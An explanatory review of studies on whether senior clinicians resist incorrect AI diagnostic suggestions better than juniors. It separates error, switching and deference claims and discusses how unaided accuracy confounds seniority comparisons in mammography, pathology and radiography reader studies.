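# Separating experience from baseline accuracy in studies of clinicians' reliance on AI

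## What does it mean to say that experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice?

Many clinicians now read X-rays, mammograms, tissue slides and other medical images with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). The software displays a suggestion with the image, such as a probability of disease or a coloured box around a suspicious spot, and the clinician looks at both before deciding. Some suggestions are wrong, and a clinician who follows a wrong one may miss a cancer or send a healthy patient for a biopsy.

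A common view is that wrong AI advice misleads mostly junior clinicians and that senior clinicians resist it. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review article, states that inexperienced radiologists are more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of student and qualified radiographers, makes the same claim about less experienced clinicians in general.

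Saying that experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice can mean at least three things. Suppose a junior and a senior doctor read the same 100 wrist X-rays, all of which show a fracture, and an AI tool reports "no fracture" on every one. Protection may mean that the senior makes fewer wrong diagnoses than the junior (the error claim). It may mean that the senior abandons fewer correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer (the switching claim). Or it may mean that the senior defers to the AI less than would a junior who reads wrist X-rays equally well without help (the deference claim).

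The error claim can be true when the other two are false. A junior who misreads many wrist X-rays alone will also misread many when the AI is wrong, even without looking at the AI's answer. The switching claim excludes such errors because it concerns only answers that were initially right. Skill can still produce a difference in switching, because a doctor who sees the fracture line clearly has better reason to keep the diagnosis than one who sees it less clearly. Only the deference claim separates experience from skill. It is harder to interpret, however, because accuracy may be a confounder (a common cause that makes two things vary together) or a mediator (a step through which experience has its effect), and a comparison of equally accurate doctors means something different in each case.

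### The terms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own reading of the evidence should have led to a different conclusion. For example, a radiologist sees a suspicious mass on a mammogram but reports it as benign after noticing that the AI rated it benign. The idea came into medicine from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not detect it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

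Later authors have defined automation bias loosely. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automation, while Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, define it as a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems. Neither definition specifies what researchers should count. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) notes that most research counts every acceptance of false advice. It proposes counting only cases in which a pathologist first reached a correct evaluation independently and then abandoned it for the AI's incorrect one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, also uses this narrower count. The broader count bears on the error claim and the narrower one on the switching claim, so two papers can both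 report more automation bias among juniors but have measured different things. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in the systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, criticised "large discrepancies" in how studies report the bias and noted that few reported a statistical test of it against a control condition.

Reliance is a broader notion: how far a clinician's decision depends on the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. A pathologist who raises a tumour's grade because the AI suggested the higher grade has relied on it, and may have been wise to. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, calls it over-reliance when users accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a formal definition. Write *y*<sup>H</sup> for the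 human's recommendation, *y*<sup>AI</sup> for the AI's, and *a* for the final choice. The level of reliance is then

Pr[*a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup>],

the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human's. The condition matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses, nobody can infer reliance from a case on which the human and the AI agreed from the start.

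The switch rate is the share of initially correct answers that a reader changes to wrong ones after wrong advice. A doctor who correctly diagnoses 50 fractures and drops 5 of those diagnoses when the AI disagrees has a switch rate of 10%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the same name more broadly, for any switch to the AI's answer after a disagreement, including switches that correct a mistake.

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which several clinicians, called readers, judge the same or similar cases, usually with and without AI. For example, ten dermatologists might each classify the same 100 photographs of moles. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on images, describes the typical study as a set of readers evaluating a set of cases under two or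 more conditions. If every reader reads every case, as in the dermatology example, the study is "fully crossed". In most of the 29 experiments reviewed in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023), the cases came from archives, and the readers were simulating a diagnosis, not treating a patient. Researchers may also include a higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, and the FDA warns that this will probably change how readers perform.

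Unaided accuracy, or baseline accuracy, is the share of cases that a reader gets right without AI advice. A radiologist who correctly classifies 80 of 100 chest X-rays alone has an unaided accuracy of 80%. An answer is right if it agrees with a reference standard, such as the patient's later medical record or an expert panel's verdict. Seniority means years in practice, training grade or title, and researchers use different cutoffs to separate senior from junior readers. Nuutinen and Leskelä list studies that compare residents with chest radiologists and trainees with staff radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, split their radiologists at the median of six years' experience. They treat years of experience as an indirect measure of diagnostic skill and distinguish it from a direct measure, the reader's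 performance on the cases in the study.

Gain is a reader's accuracy with AI minus the same reader's accuracy without it. A dermatologist who classifies 70 of 100 moles correctly alone and 76 with AI has a gain of 6 percentage points. The gain is negative if AI makes the reader less accurate. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, computes this gain from radiologists' judgments of chest X-rays. Yu and colleagues use the same experiment but score the distance between the radiologist's stated probability of disease and a reference probability. If the reference is 90% and a radiologist says 60% alone and 80% with AI, she improves by 20 points on the distance score. She gains nothing on Martin's score, because it counts only whether her probability is on the correct side of 50%, and it was both times.

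A moderator is a characteristic on which the size of an effect depends. Fatigue would be one if false alarms swayed radiologists more at the end of a night shift than at its start. People who say that experience protects clinicians usually mean that seniority moderates the effect of wrong advice. The error claim does not establish this, because it compares total errors without showing how many the advice caused.

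### Two invented readers

Two hypothetical doctors read the 100 wrist X-rays from above, first alone and then with the AI's wrong answer on the screen. There are only two possible answers, so a doctor who missed a fracture alone already agrees with the AI, and we can assume she keeps her answer.

| | Dr Adler | Dr Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Years in practice | 20 | 3 |
| Correct without AI | 70 | 90 |
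| Correct answers changed after wrong advice | 7 | 27 |
| Switch rate | 10% | 30% |
| Correct with wrong advice | 63 | 63 |
| Gain on these cases (percentage points) | −7 | −27 |

Both doctors end with 37 errors, so the error claim fails for this pair. The switching claim holds, since Dr Adler, the senior doctor, gave up a tenth of her correct answers, while Dr Brandt gave up nearly a third. The deference claim remains untested, because testing it would require a third doctor with three years in practice who also gets 70 right without AI.

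In the arithmetic, the rows for seniority, unaided accuracy and switch rate can vary independently. Dr Adler could have had the same 20 years of experience with Dr Brandt's accuracy, switch rate or both. In real groups of clinicians, however, seniors tend to be more accurate, and that alone can make the error claim true. Suppose the senior starts with 90 correct answers and the junior with 70, and each abandons 20% of them. The senior finishes with 72 right and the junior with 56. The error claim holds by 16 cases, although the two doctors were equally ready to drop a correct answer.

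Hospitals would act differently on each claim. Yu and colleagues say the findings bear on which clinicians should receive AI assistance and where training and other resources should go. If juniors simply make more errors, with or without AI, they need practice in reading images and closer supervision. If they abandon more correct answers, it makes more sense to train them in using the tool, or to have them record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. A hospital that lets seniors use a tool freely but requires a second signature from juniors assumes that the deference claim is true, or at least that seniority is a good stand-in for accuracy. If neither assumption holds, it would do better to test how well each doctor reads without AI, which would also identify seniors who read badly.

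### Four ways to build a reader study

How much of this a study can settle depends largely on whether the researchers know what each reader would have answered without the advice.

Researchers can give each reader some cases with AI and different cases without it. In the experiment that Yu and colleagues analysed, 107 of the radiologists each read 60 patient cases, 30 alone and 30 with AI. No reader saw a case twice, so memory could not affect the results. The two sets must be comparable, because easier cases in the aided set would make the AI look more helpful than it is. FDA wants the cases in all arms of a study to come from the same population. With this design, researchers can test the error claim on the aided cases where the AI was wrong. They can also partly address the deference claim, because the unaided cases give every reader a baseline. They can then check whether seniors lose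 less accuracy to wrong advice than juniors with the same unaided accuracy. They cannot test the switching claim case by case, since nobody knows what a reader would have said alone about a case that came with advice. In a variant of this design, one group of clinicians always works with AI and another never does, so no reader has both scores and researchers cannot calculate an individual's gain from AI.

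Alternatively, the readers see the same cases twice, once with AI and once without, after a break long enough to forget them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, for instance, nine readers each read 20 brain scans under both conditions. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, used the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, and the unaided session always came first. The researchers planted 8 false alarms and 4 misses among the AI's results.

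The FDA recommends a break of at least four weeks between reading sessions. In the studies that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed, breaks ran from a few hours to two months. They warn that readers remember difficult cases for a long time, but that readers' own diagnostic standards may shift over a long break. This design can be used to test the error claim and, with each reader's unaided session as the baseline, the deference claim. Researchers can also estimate switching by identifying the cases that a reader got right alone and wrong with AI. This estimate is approximate because people who read the same image twice sometimes change their minds without any advice.

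Researchers can observe switching most directly by asking for an answer before and after the advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment with this "two-step workflow": radiologists made a provisional diagnosis from the X-ray, clicked a button to reveal the AI's findings, and could then revise. This records each change of mind, case by case, and the provisional answers also measure unaided accuracy. Researchers can therefore test all three claims if they also compare juniors and seniors of similar accuracy. The method has two weaknesses. Radiologists see the image again before giving the second answer so, as Martin observes of one part of the radiology data, the comparison mixes access to AI with repeat exposure to the case. And readers who have just committed to a diagnosis may stick with it more than they would in a clinic where the AI's marks are there from the start.

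In other studies, such as the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, readers get advice on every case and never give an unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, reports that 27 radiologists, in three groups by experience, read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images. The researchers supplied the suggestions, but the readers believed they came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. This design resembles a clinic in which the software is always on, and it is a fair test of the error claim. Comparing a reader's accuracy under right and wrong suggestions also shows how closely the final answers track the advice. But when a junior radiologist's wrong answer matches the wrong suggestion,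 the data don't show whether she gave up a correct reading or would have made the same mistake alone.

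## What have studies that group clinicians by seniority reported?

Psychologists had reasons to expect senior clinicians to resist wrong advice before anyone tested the idea with modern AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, summarises research in which experts recalled relevant knowledge faster than novices and were better at ignoring irrelevant information. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes Arnold and colleagues' 1998 theory of technology dominance, which holds that people with little experience of a task rely too heavily on automated aids. The paper also cites Dreiseitl and Binder, who reported in 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis if a decision support system disagreed with it.

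Most of the later comparisons point the same way, though they differ a good deal in what they measured.

### Mammograms

Researchers who say experience protects clinicians often cite the experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. It included 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the team classed 11 of the 27 radiologists as inexperienced, 11 as moderately experienced and 5 as very experienced.

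| Group | Radiologists | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

On the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong grade, inexperienced radiologists graded an average of two or three correctly, while very experienced radiologists graded five or six correctly. This is good evidence that inexperienced radiologists make more errors when the AI is wrong.

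Statisticians use a separate test, for an interaction between seniority and advice, to find out whether seniority changes the effect of the wrong suggestions. They calculate how far accuracy falls in each group and ask whether chance could explain the difference between the falls. In the mammography experiment, accuracy fell by 23 points more in the inexperienced group than in the very experienced group. The paper's abstract gives no test of that difference, but its averages and standard deviations allow a rough one. Even on the least favourable assumption about how a radiologist's two scores are related, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20. In the moderately experienced group, however, accuracy fell by only 3 points less than in the inexperienced group, which chance could easily explain. Nearly all of the apparent protection from experience therefore comes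 from the five radiologists in the very experienced group.

Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far the wrong suggestions shifted each radiologist's grades. When the suggested category was too high, which in practice can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, the inexperienced group had an average bias score of 4.0, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Both differences from the inexperienced group were statistically significant. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own grading skill at a median of 2, which suggests a reason for their higher bias scores. Whether they were wrong to defer to the AI depends on how well they could grade mammograms alone.

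Accounts of the experiment differ on how much experience each group had. RSNA, which publishes the journal, reports in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years for the three groups. Diagnostic Imaging gives 5, 13 and 129.6 months (just under 11 years) of experience with mammograms. The most likely explanation is that the larger figures count all years in radiology and the smaller ones count only time spent reading mammograms.

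It is still unclear how long the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), an article for patients, reports zero to two months, while Diagnostic Imaging reports a mean of five months. On either figure, the group had at most about a year less experience than the moderately experienced group, whereas the very experienced group had almost ten years more than either. It is therefore not surprising that the two less experienced groups performed almost alike.

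The experiment's most serious gap is that the radiologists did not also read the mammograms unaided, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The similar scores with correct suggestions don't show unaided accuracy, because a radiologist who can't grade a mammogram can still copy the correct category from the screen. The published results are therefore consistent with either a small or a large effect of the wrong suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 30% of the 12 crucial mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 10 percentage points. If they would have graded 70% correctly, the drop was about 50 points.

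A later mammography experiment included unaided readings, so the researchers could directly estimate the harm when the AI missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to assess cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with AI. False alarms did no such damage: on healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers were right 21% of the time alone and 39% with AI. The article mentions no comparison between junior and senior readers.

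### Pathologists, radiographers and general practitioners

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* did include an unaided reading. Its participants were 25 pathologists, 2 residents and 1 other member of pathology staff. They looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells belonged to a tumour, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers then gave every aided estimate a reliance score. If *I* is the pathologist's initial estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* the final one, the score is

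|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved 10 of the 30 points toward the AI, so her score is about 0.33. A score of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a score of 1 means she adopted the AI's. The average score was 0.51.

Participants reported their years of experience in four bands: under 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15. The reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09), after adjustment for participants' confidence in their answers. The model therefore predicts that a pathologist with more than 15 years' experience will score 0.18 lower than one with less than five. This is a sizeable difference on a scale from 0 to 1, but only two participants were in the lowest band and 15 in the highest.

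It is less clear what the result means for wrong advice. The score rises when a pathologist moves towards the AI, whether or not the AI is right, so a low score can reflect healthy scepticism or a refusal of good advice. It also rises when a pathologist changes her mind for reasons unrelated to the AI. If the pathologist who first said 30% says 20% two weeks later, she has moved away from the AI's 60% but still scores 10/50, or 0.2. Juniors whose estimates vary more between occasions would therefore look more reliant even if they never looked at the AI's estimate.

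The researchers could have examined some of this, since they knew how far each participant's unaided estimates were from the truth. But they did not include that error in the model with experience, or test whether experience mattered more when the AI was wrong. They also counted 38 cases in which a participant abandoned a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. That count is closer to the switching claim than the general reliance score, which they used in the experience analysis.

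*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a larger experiment with X-rays of the arm and hand. In it, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each assessed three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21. They first decided whether the images showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's verdict. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

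After seeing the AI's verdict, students reported changing their minds in 32.7% of their responses and qualified radiographers in 19.3%, a statistically significant difference. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they are not switch rates. For wrong advice alone, the researchers compared accuracy before and after all the feedback. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, the qualified group gained 14.7 points and the students 13.0. The qualified radiographers therefore benefited at least as much from good advice and lost less from bad advice, which is consistent with experience helping people tell the two apart.

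These differences are not robust, however. On examinations where the AI was wrong, students gave only 53 final answers and qualified radiographers gave 39. The percentages above average the results across examinations. When all the published answers are pooled instead, accuracy falls by 6.4 points among students and 4.1 among qualified radiographers, and most of the contrast disappears. Participants also found the task hard. Students were right 49.9% of the time without AI, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, and more than 40% of participants viewed the images on a mobile phone. Students who are guessing have little accuracy to lose by accepting the AI's answer. The researchers analysed accuracy by group and did not follow individuals, so the unaided scores cannot show whether students and qualified radiographers of equal skill responded differently.

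In a 2014 study, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt asked 26 general practitioners in the United Kingdom to prescribe for 20 hypothetical patients, showed them advice from a simulated decision support system, and let them change their prescriptions. The doctors corrected a wrong prescription in 13.1% of cases and changed a correct one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Those with less clinical experience changed their prescriptions more often. As with the radiographers, this finding covers all changes, whether for better or worse. Less experienced doctors may have made more changes because more of their initial prescriptions were wrong.

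### Residents and trainees

The sharpest contrast between juniors and seniors comes from an experiment with a language model. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast imaging cases, each with a description of the scan and an estimated risk of cancer. Two radiologists checked the cases and agreed on the correct answers. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable risk estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each of the 20 residents saw only one version of each case. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast radiology.

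Early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with suitable estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. Advanced residents hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%, and their odds of following a misleading estimate were about a tenth of the early-stage residents' odds. They also seemed to notice when something was wrong, rating their confidence in the misleading estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents.

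Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested the fall within each group and found it significant only for early-stage residents. That does not establish that the two falls differ, since one result can reach significance while another narrowly misses it. The published confidence intervals allow a direct comparison. For recommendations, early-stage residents lost about 31 points more than advanced ones, with an interval of roughly 13 to 48, so the difference is probably real. For the BI-RADS category that residents gave each case, the difference in falls was 16 points, with an interval from about −3 to 35, and could plausibly be due to chance. Both of these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the calculation ignores that each resident answered many cases.

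Differences in skill could also explain these results. Even with suitable estimates, early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category in 57.3% of cases and advanced residents in 88.0%. Early-stage residents were right in only 44.0% of malignant cases with the AI's help, which the researchers say may partly reflect a gap in skill unrelated to AI. The experiment had no unaided condition to measure that gap. The residents also worked from written findings rather than scans, so the results concern what doctors do about a described abnormality and provide little evidence of whether they would see it.

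*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a recent study, tested whether wrong AI advice affects trainees and trained clinicians differently. Clinicians diagnosed children with the help of an AI system and were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was not. The effect of the suggestion's correctness differed significantly between clinicians who had completed training and those who had not (interaction p = 0.031). This interaction test gives firmer evidence of a difference than testing each group separately would. It does not show whether trained clinicians responded differently because of their years of practice or because they were better at diagnosing autism.

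Two smaller studies fit the general pattern. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that the AI's false alarms raised suspicion mainly among inexperienced readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which used images of ear infections, reports that a measure of automation bias declined steadily from medical students to doctors with 11 or more years' experience.

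### Experts who followed wrong advice or rejected good advice

Wrong advice can still mislead senior clinicians. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the cases correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong advice to affect less experienced radiologists but was surprised that it also affected highly experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that experience reduced the effect in this experiment but did not eliminate it.

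In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 clinicians to diagnose images of skin lesions with and without AI support. The least experienced gained most from good support, but when the researchers made the AI give wrong answers, it misled clinicians at every level, including experts. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave diagnostic advice on chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other doctors made more mistakes when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source.

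These two papers undermine the idea that experts are immune to being misled by AI. They are weaker evidence against the idea that experts are less vulnerable, because both groups can lose accuracy while the less experienced group loses more. Gaube and colleagues also compared specialties. A young radiologist has more practice with chest X-rays than an internist near retirement, so their study is better evidence about task expertise than about years in medicine.

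Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists and found that years of experience did not reliably predict how AI affected each of them.

Resisting AI can also lead to wrong diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners recorded a decision before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to start with the right answer, receive a correct suggestion and still finish with the wrong answer. Non-experts were more likely to change a wrong answer to the right one after a correct suggestion.

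Senior clinicians who pay little attention to AI will keep more of their correct answers when the AI is wrong, but also more of their incorrect answers when it is right. If researchers look only at wrong advice, these clinicians will appear to have better judgment when they may just be ignoring the AI. The radiography results do not fit this explanation well, because the qualified group gained from correct advice. But in the pathology study, general indifference to the AI would be enough to produce the lower reliance scores.

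Studies of AI's benefits suggest that junior clinicians respond more than senior ones to both correct and incorrect advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, cites Taiwanese research that found a significant interaction between AI and seniority, with the most junior readers improving most. It compares this with the mammography results and concludes that juniors have the most to gain from a correct alert and the most to lose from an incorrect one. Juniors would show this pattern if they were more deferential, but also if they were less sure of what they saw. In the pneumothorax study itself, however, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so AI still helped senior clinicians.

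### What counted as experience

Researchers call very different people "experienced". In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues compared five radiology residents who had spent up to six months in breast imaging with five who had spent between six and twelve. The more experienced residents had no more practice than the moderately experienced readers in the German mammography study, who averaged 13 months. The pathology researchers grouped together everyone with less than five years' experience. The senior group of radiographers included three people who had practised for a year or less.

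Seniority also tends to coincide with other differences between clinicians. The advanced residents who worked on ChatGPT's cases were further on in their training and had all completed a breast rotation, so either could explain why they resisted the misleading estimates. A hospital would want to know which, because it can send first-year residents on a breast rotation without waiting for them to gain four years of practice.

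The groups are often very small too. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found 13 studies with enough detail to compare readers with under 5, 5 to 9, and 10 or more years' experience. Several suggested that AI helped the less experienced readers more, but many had only one reader in a group, so an apparent effect of seniority could reflect that reader's habits. Cîrlig and colleagues treated their comparison of two groups of five residents as exploratory because the groups were so small.

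The table below covers the main group comparisons published since 2023. "Interaction test" here means a direct test of whether the effect of wrong advice, compared with right advice or no advice, differed by seniority.

| Study | Measure of experience | Readers per group, junior to senior | Unaided accuracy measured? | Interaction tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Three levels of experience with mammograms | 11, 11, 5 | No | None in the abstract |
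| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Self-reported years, in four bands | 2, 8, 3, 15 | Yes, but left out of the experience analysis | No |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Student or qualified | 54, 40 | Yes, analysed by group | No result reported |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Year of residency, with a breast rotation for all seniors | 10, 10 | No | No |
| *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* | Months in breast imaging | 5, 5 | Yes, in a separate first session | No, descriptive comparison only |

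## Is unaided accuracy a confounder, or the way experience works?

Juniors must be less accurate on their own for a difference in skill to explain why they follow wrong advice more often. The evidence that they are less accurate is mixed, partly because "senior" may refer to years in practice, a job title, a specialty or a caseload, and these do not predict accuracy equally well.

### Years in practice

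*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes. They did better on every outcome in only one evaluation.

Most of these evaluations tested knowledge or compliance with guidelines, which can go out of date. In one survey, doctors under 40 knew more than older colleagues about which treatments improve survival after a heart attack. Reading an X-ray may depend more on practice. Choudhry and colleagues accept that doctors with longer careers may be better diagnosticians and say that nobody had tested this rigorously. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found that patients of older surgeons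 generally had lower mortality. In medical care the evidence favoured younger physicians, but it came from only three studies.

Mammography offers better evidence about reading images. In *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances*, Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022) analysed results from 905 radiologists and breast physicians, each of whom had read at least one set of 60 mammograms without AI. They scored each reader by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

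| Characteristic | Average AUC, by group |
|---|---|
| Years reading mammograms | Under 3: 0.79; 3 to 9: 0.83; 10 to 17: 0.86; 18 or more: 0.85 |
| Mammograms read per week | None: 0.70; under 20: 0.78; 20 to 50: 0.84; over 200: 0.87 |
| Fellowship (extra specialist training) | No: 0.82; yes: 0.85 |
| Job title | Breast physician: 0.84; radiologist: 0.83 |

Readers improved with experience for about the first ten years and then levelled off. But readers with similar experience differed a lot, and on these figures years of experience account for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reader with under three years' experience would outscore one with 18 years or more about three times in ten. Experience is probably linked somewhat more closely to real skill than to these scores, because luck affects a score on 60 cases and some of the nine test sets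 were harder than others.

An older American study, *Association of volume and volume-independent factors with accuracy in screening mammogram interpretation* (Beam, Conant and Sickles, 2003), found the opposite trend among 110 radiologists who read mammograms from 148 women. Sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader detects, fell by an estimated 0.76% for each year since residency. That would be a fall of about 15% over 20 years, although the confidence interval runs from almost nothing to 35%.

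These studies may disagree partly because experience changes how suspicious an image must look before a radiologist recalls the patient. In *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists*, radiologists with more years of experience detected fewer cancers but raised fewer false alarms. Once the researchers allowed for this difference in threshold, years of experience had no clear association with accuracy. *Radiologist characteristics associated with interpretive performance of diagnostic mammography* (2007) similarly reports that more recently trained radiologists had a lower threshold, so they caught more cancers and raised more false alarms.

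When two groups differ in their threshold for calling a case abnormal, either can look more accurate, depending on the proportion of cases with disease. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave 30 mammograms with cancer and 170 without to 21 radiologists who read mammograms routinely. Those over 45 detected 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 68% of the healthy women. Younger radiologists detected 90% and cleared 58%. Across the full set, the older group was right about 70% of the time and the younger group 63%. With equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, the two groups would be almost equally accurate, and on cancers alone the younger group would be nine points more accurate.

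Studies that compare juniors and seniors of equal unaided accuracy may be matching them on the wrong measure. If the AI's wrong advice is always "no cancer", the relevant baseline is how many cancers each reader detects alone. Two radiologists who both score 70% on a mostly healthy set may differ considerably in how many cancers they detect.

### Titles, specialties and caseloads

Job title may predict accuracy better at the start of a career than later. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot study, radiologists with up to ten years in their post had a sensitivity of 72.2%, against 53.3% for trainees. But radiologists who read at most 20 cases a week correctly cleared 74.6% of healthy cases, while those who read 101 to 200 cleared 58.8%. Whether experience appears to help or harm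 accuracy may therefore depend on whether it is measured by title or by caseload.

Findings on caseload also conflict across larger studies. Gandomkar and colleagues found that higher caseload was associated with higher scores, but Beam and colleagues found no significant association between current caseload and accuracy. Molins and colleagues found no significant difference between routine readers above and below 5,000 mammograms a year. They did find that routine readers cleared 66% of healthy women, compared with 56% for radiologists who read mammograms rarely or were still in training.

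These results may be reconciled if a little regular practice helps a lot and more adds less. In the table above, the average AUC is 0.06 higher for readers with 20 to 50 mammograms a week than for those with under 20, but only another 0.03 higher for the busiest group. Even the least busy routine reader in the study by Molins and colleagues read 1,890 mammograms a year, or about 36 a week, and so was already past the range where accuracy improves fastest.

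Specialty is another, separate aspect of experience. *Radiologist characteristics associated with interpretive performance of screening mammography* (Lee, Moy and colleagues) examined the records of 1,223 American radiologists. Breast imaging specialists were more likely than general radiologists to reach an acceptable standard on four of seven measures, including cancer detection rate. A general radiologist may therefore be worse at reading mammograms than a breast specialist with many fewer years in practice.

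Experience with AI tools could, in principle, change how much clinicians defer to AI without changing their unaided accuracy. A radiologist who has used a program for a year may have learned that it mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs, and may ignore those alerts without having become better at reading X-rays. Yu and colleagues also asked their radiologists about experience with AI tools and specialist training in chest imaging. Neither predicted the effect of AI more reliably than years in practice, and combining all three did not improve the prediction.

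### Two explanations for the same results

Suppose the senior clinicians at a hospital are more accurate than the junior ones and also drop fewer correct answers after wrong advice. At least two explanations are possible. Researchers often draw such explanations as diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

In the selection diagram, arrows run from aptitude to both seniority and accuracy. People with a good eye for images are more likely to stay in radiology and so become senior. Another arrow runs from accuracy to deference, because better readers have more reason to trust their own diagnoses. No arrow starts at seniority, so practice itself doesn't change deference. Aptitude is the confounder, and researchers measure it by unaided accuracy. If seniority means a title, accuracy may itself be the confounder, because hospitals may promote their most accurate readers.

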